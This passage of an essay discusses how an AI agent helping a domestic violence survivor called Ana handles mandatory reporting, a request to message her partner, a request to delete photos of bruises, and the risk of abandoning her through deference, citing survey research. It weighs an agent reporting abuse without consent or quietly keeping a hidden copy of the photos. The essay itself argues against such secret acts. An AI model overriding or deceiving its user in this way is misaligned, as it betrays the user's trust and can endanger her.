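Advocates for survivors usually try to follow the survivor's lead, but the law may require them to report what they hear. According to Lippy and colleagues, all adults in 18 American states had to report suspected child abuse or neglect, and laws in most states counted exposure to domestic violence as harm to a child. *Service Providers' Attitudes Toward Mandatory Reporting of Intimate Partner Violence* sets out the case for similar duties to report violence between adults. A report can protect victims, spare them from having to report a partner themselves, and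 create a record that may help in court.

Lippy and colleagues surveyed 2,462 survivors who contacted the US National Domestic Violence Hotline by online chat in 2015. More than a third (35%) had avoided asking someone for help because they feared that the person would have to report the abuse. Of those who were warned about reporting, 60.7% changed what they said. Among those whose abuse was reported, 51.2% said the report made things much worse and 1.8% said it made things much better. Many women feared losing their children, and some did lose them.

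Vølstad, Douglas and Vatnar (2025), in *Mandatory Reporting of Intimate Partner Violence*, found almost the opposite in Norway. They questioned 86 victims, and in 39 cases a professional had used the duty to report. Of these 39 victims, 64% said they were better off overall, although 42% also described negative consequences for themselves.

Both samples probably exaggerate the difference. People who contact a hotline are still looking for help, so that sample would often miss survivors whom a report had made safe. Most of the Norwegians came through shelters and were no longer with the violent partner. Thirty-three of the 39 had experienced a report made with their consent, 18 had experienced one made without it, and 12 had experienced both. Making a report with someone's consent is closer to following their wishes than overriding them.

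Under Norwegian law, anyone who thinks that severe or persistent domestic violence is certain or most likely to happen must try to avert it, even if they have a duty of confidentiality. They can report it, but the law also lets them prevent it "by other means", which is a useful middle course. Helping a mother and child reach a shelter might be enough.

If Ana's son has overheard a shouting match, the agent should respond differently than if he has been injured or imprisoned. If there is time, it should tell Ana its concerns and offer to help her contact a doctor, a lawyer or child protection herself. Authorities may hold her responsible for the abuse, and making contact herself gives her a chance to show that she is protecting him. The Nation's *I'd Rather Take a Beating Than Catch a CPS Case* describes survivors who tell as little as possible to services that could help them with housing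 and childcare. VAWnet, an online library on violence against women, argues that reporting harms Black and Brown families most.

These are strong reasons against automatic reports, but a child in immediate danger still needs help if Ana refuses or cannot answer. Before users confide in an agent, developers should tell them whether the agent or the company's staff may report them. A warning will make some people say less, but without one, users could lose their privacy, and perhaps their children, because of a rule they did not know about.

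### A request to go home

On Thursday Ana asks only for a message. She could send it herself in a few seconds, so a refusal would do little to protect her, and it could endanger her if her partner is expecting to hear from her. She may also know things that make going home her safest choice.

But sending the message tells him when to expect her, and he may have written it. If it came from an unfamiliar device or included the code phrase for "he is here", the agent would have good reason to pause. Otherwise, it should offer to show her the wording and send the message if she confirms. It should keep the room and, if there is a safe time before she leaves, tell her the room is still hers and ask whether she wants to plan the return.

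Some people would want the agent to do more, given what she said on Monday. If she had described an attempt to strangle her, for example, the agent should try harder to reach her privately and put her in touch with an advocate, but it still shouldn't secretly hold back the message.

### A request to hide evidence

Suppose Ana asks the agent to delete photographs of her bruises. Her partner may be about to search her phone, in which case deleting them could prevent an attack. The photographs are hers, and she may not want a prosecution. *Communicating with Survivors Using Messaging* suggests that survivors who think someone is monitoring their phone might delete their message history.

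But she may need the photographs later to get a protection order or keep custody of a child, and the request to delete them may have come from her partner. *Safe Contact Methods* warns that some steps taken for safety can destroy evidence of abuse, and advises making a plan first. The agent could offer to copy the photographs to an account that only she can open, or send them to her lawyer, before deleting them from the phone.

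Ana could recover the photographs from a folder of recently deleted items, but her partner may be able to as well, so the email guide encourages survivors to clear that folder. If she understands what she would lose and still wants the photographs gone, the agent should usually delete them. Keeping a secret copy would deceive her, and her partner might find it. If the police or a court has asked for the photographs, deleting them could be a crime. In that case, or if the photographs show harm to a child, the agent should decline to delete them and suggest that she speak to a lawyer.

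### When deference becomes abandonment

An agent can follow every instruction Ana gives and still leave her without support. It might send Thursday's message, cancel the room to save money, and never mention shelters again, reasoning that she has made her choice. A support worker who left the decision to her would keep offering information, make sure she knew how to get back in touch, and help her plan a return as carefully as an escape.

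Ana's options after the agent defers therefore matter. If she goes home but still has a room she can use until Sunday, a safe way to ask for help and some money her partner can't reach, she can change her mind. If the agent has given up all of these, her choice on Thursday will be harder to reverse than she may have intended.

The opposite danger is that the agent raises the subject too often. If it brings up Monday every evening, Ana may feel judged and stop using it, and her partner is more likely to read one of the reminders. Ana could set the limit herself, for example by asking it to check in once a week while she is at work. If she tells it to stop asking, it should stop, but still help at once if she asks for help again.
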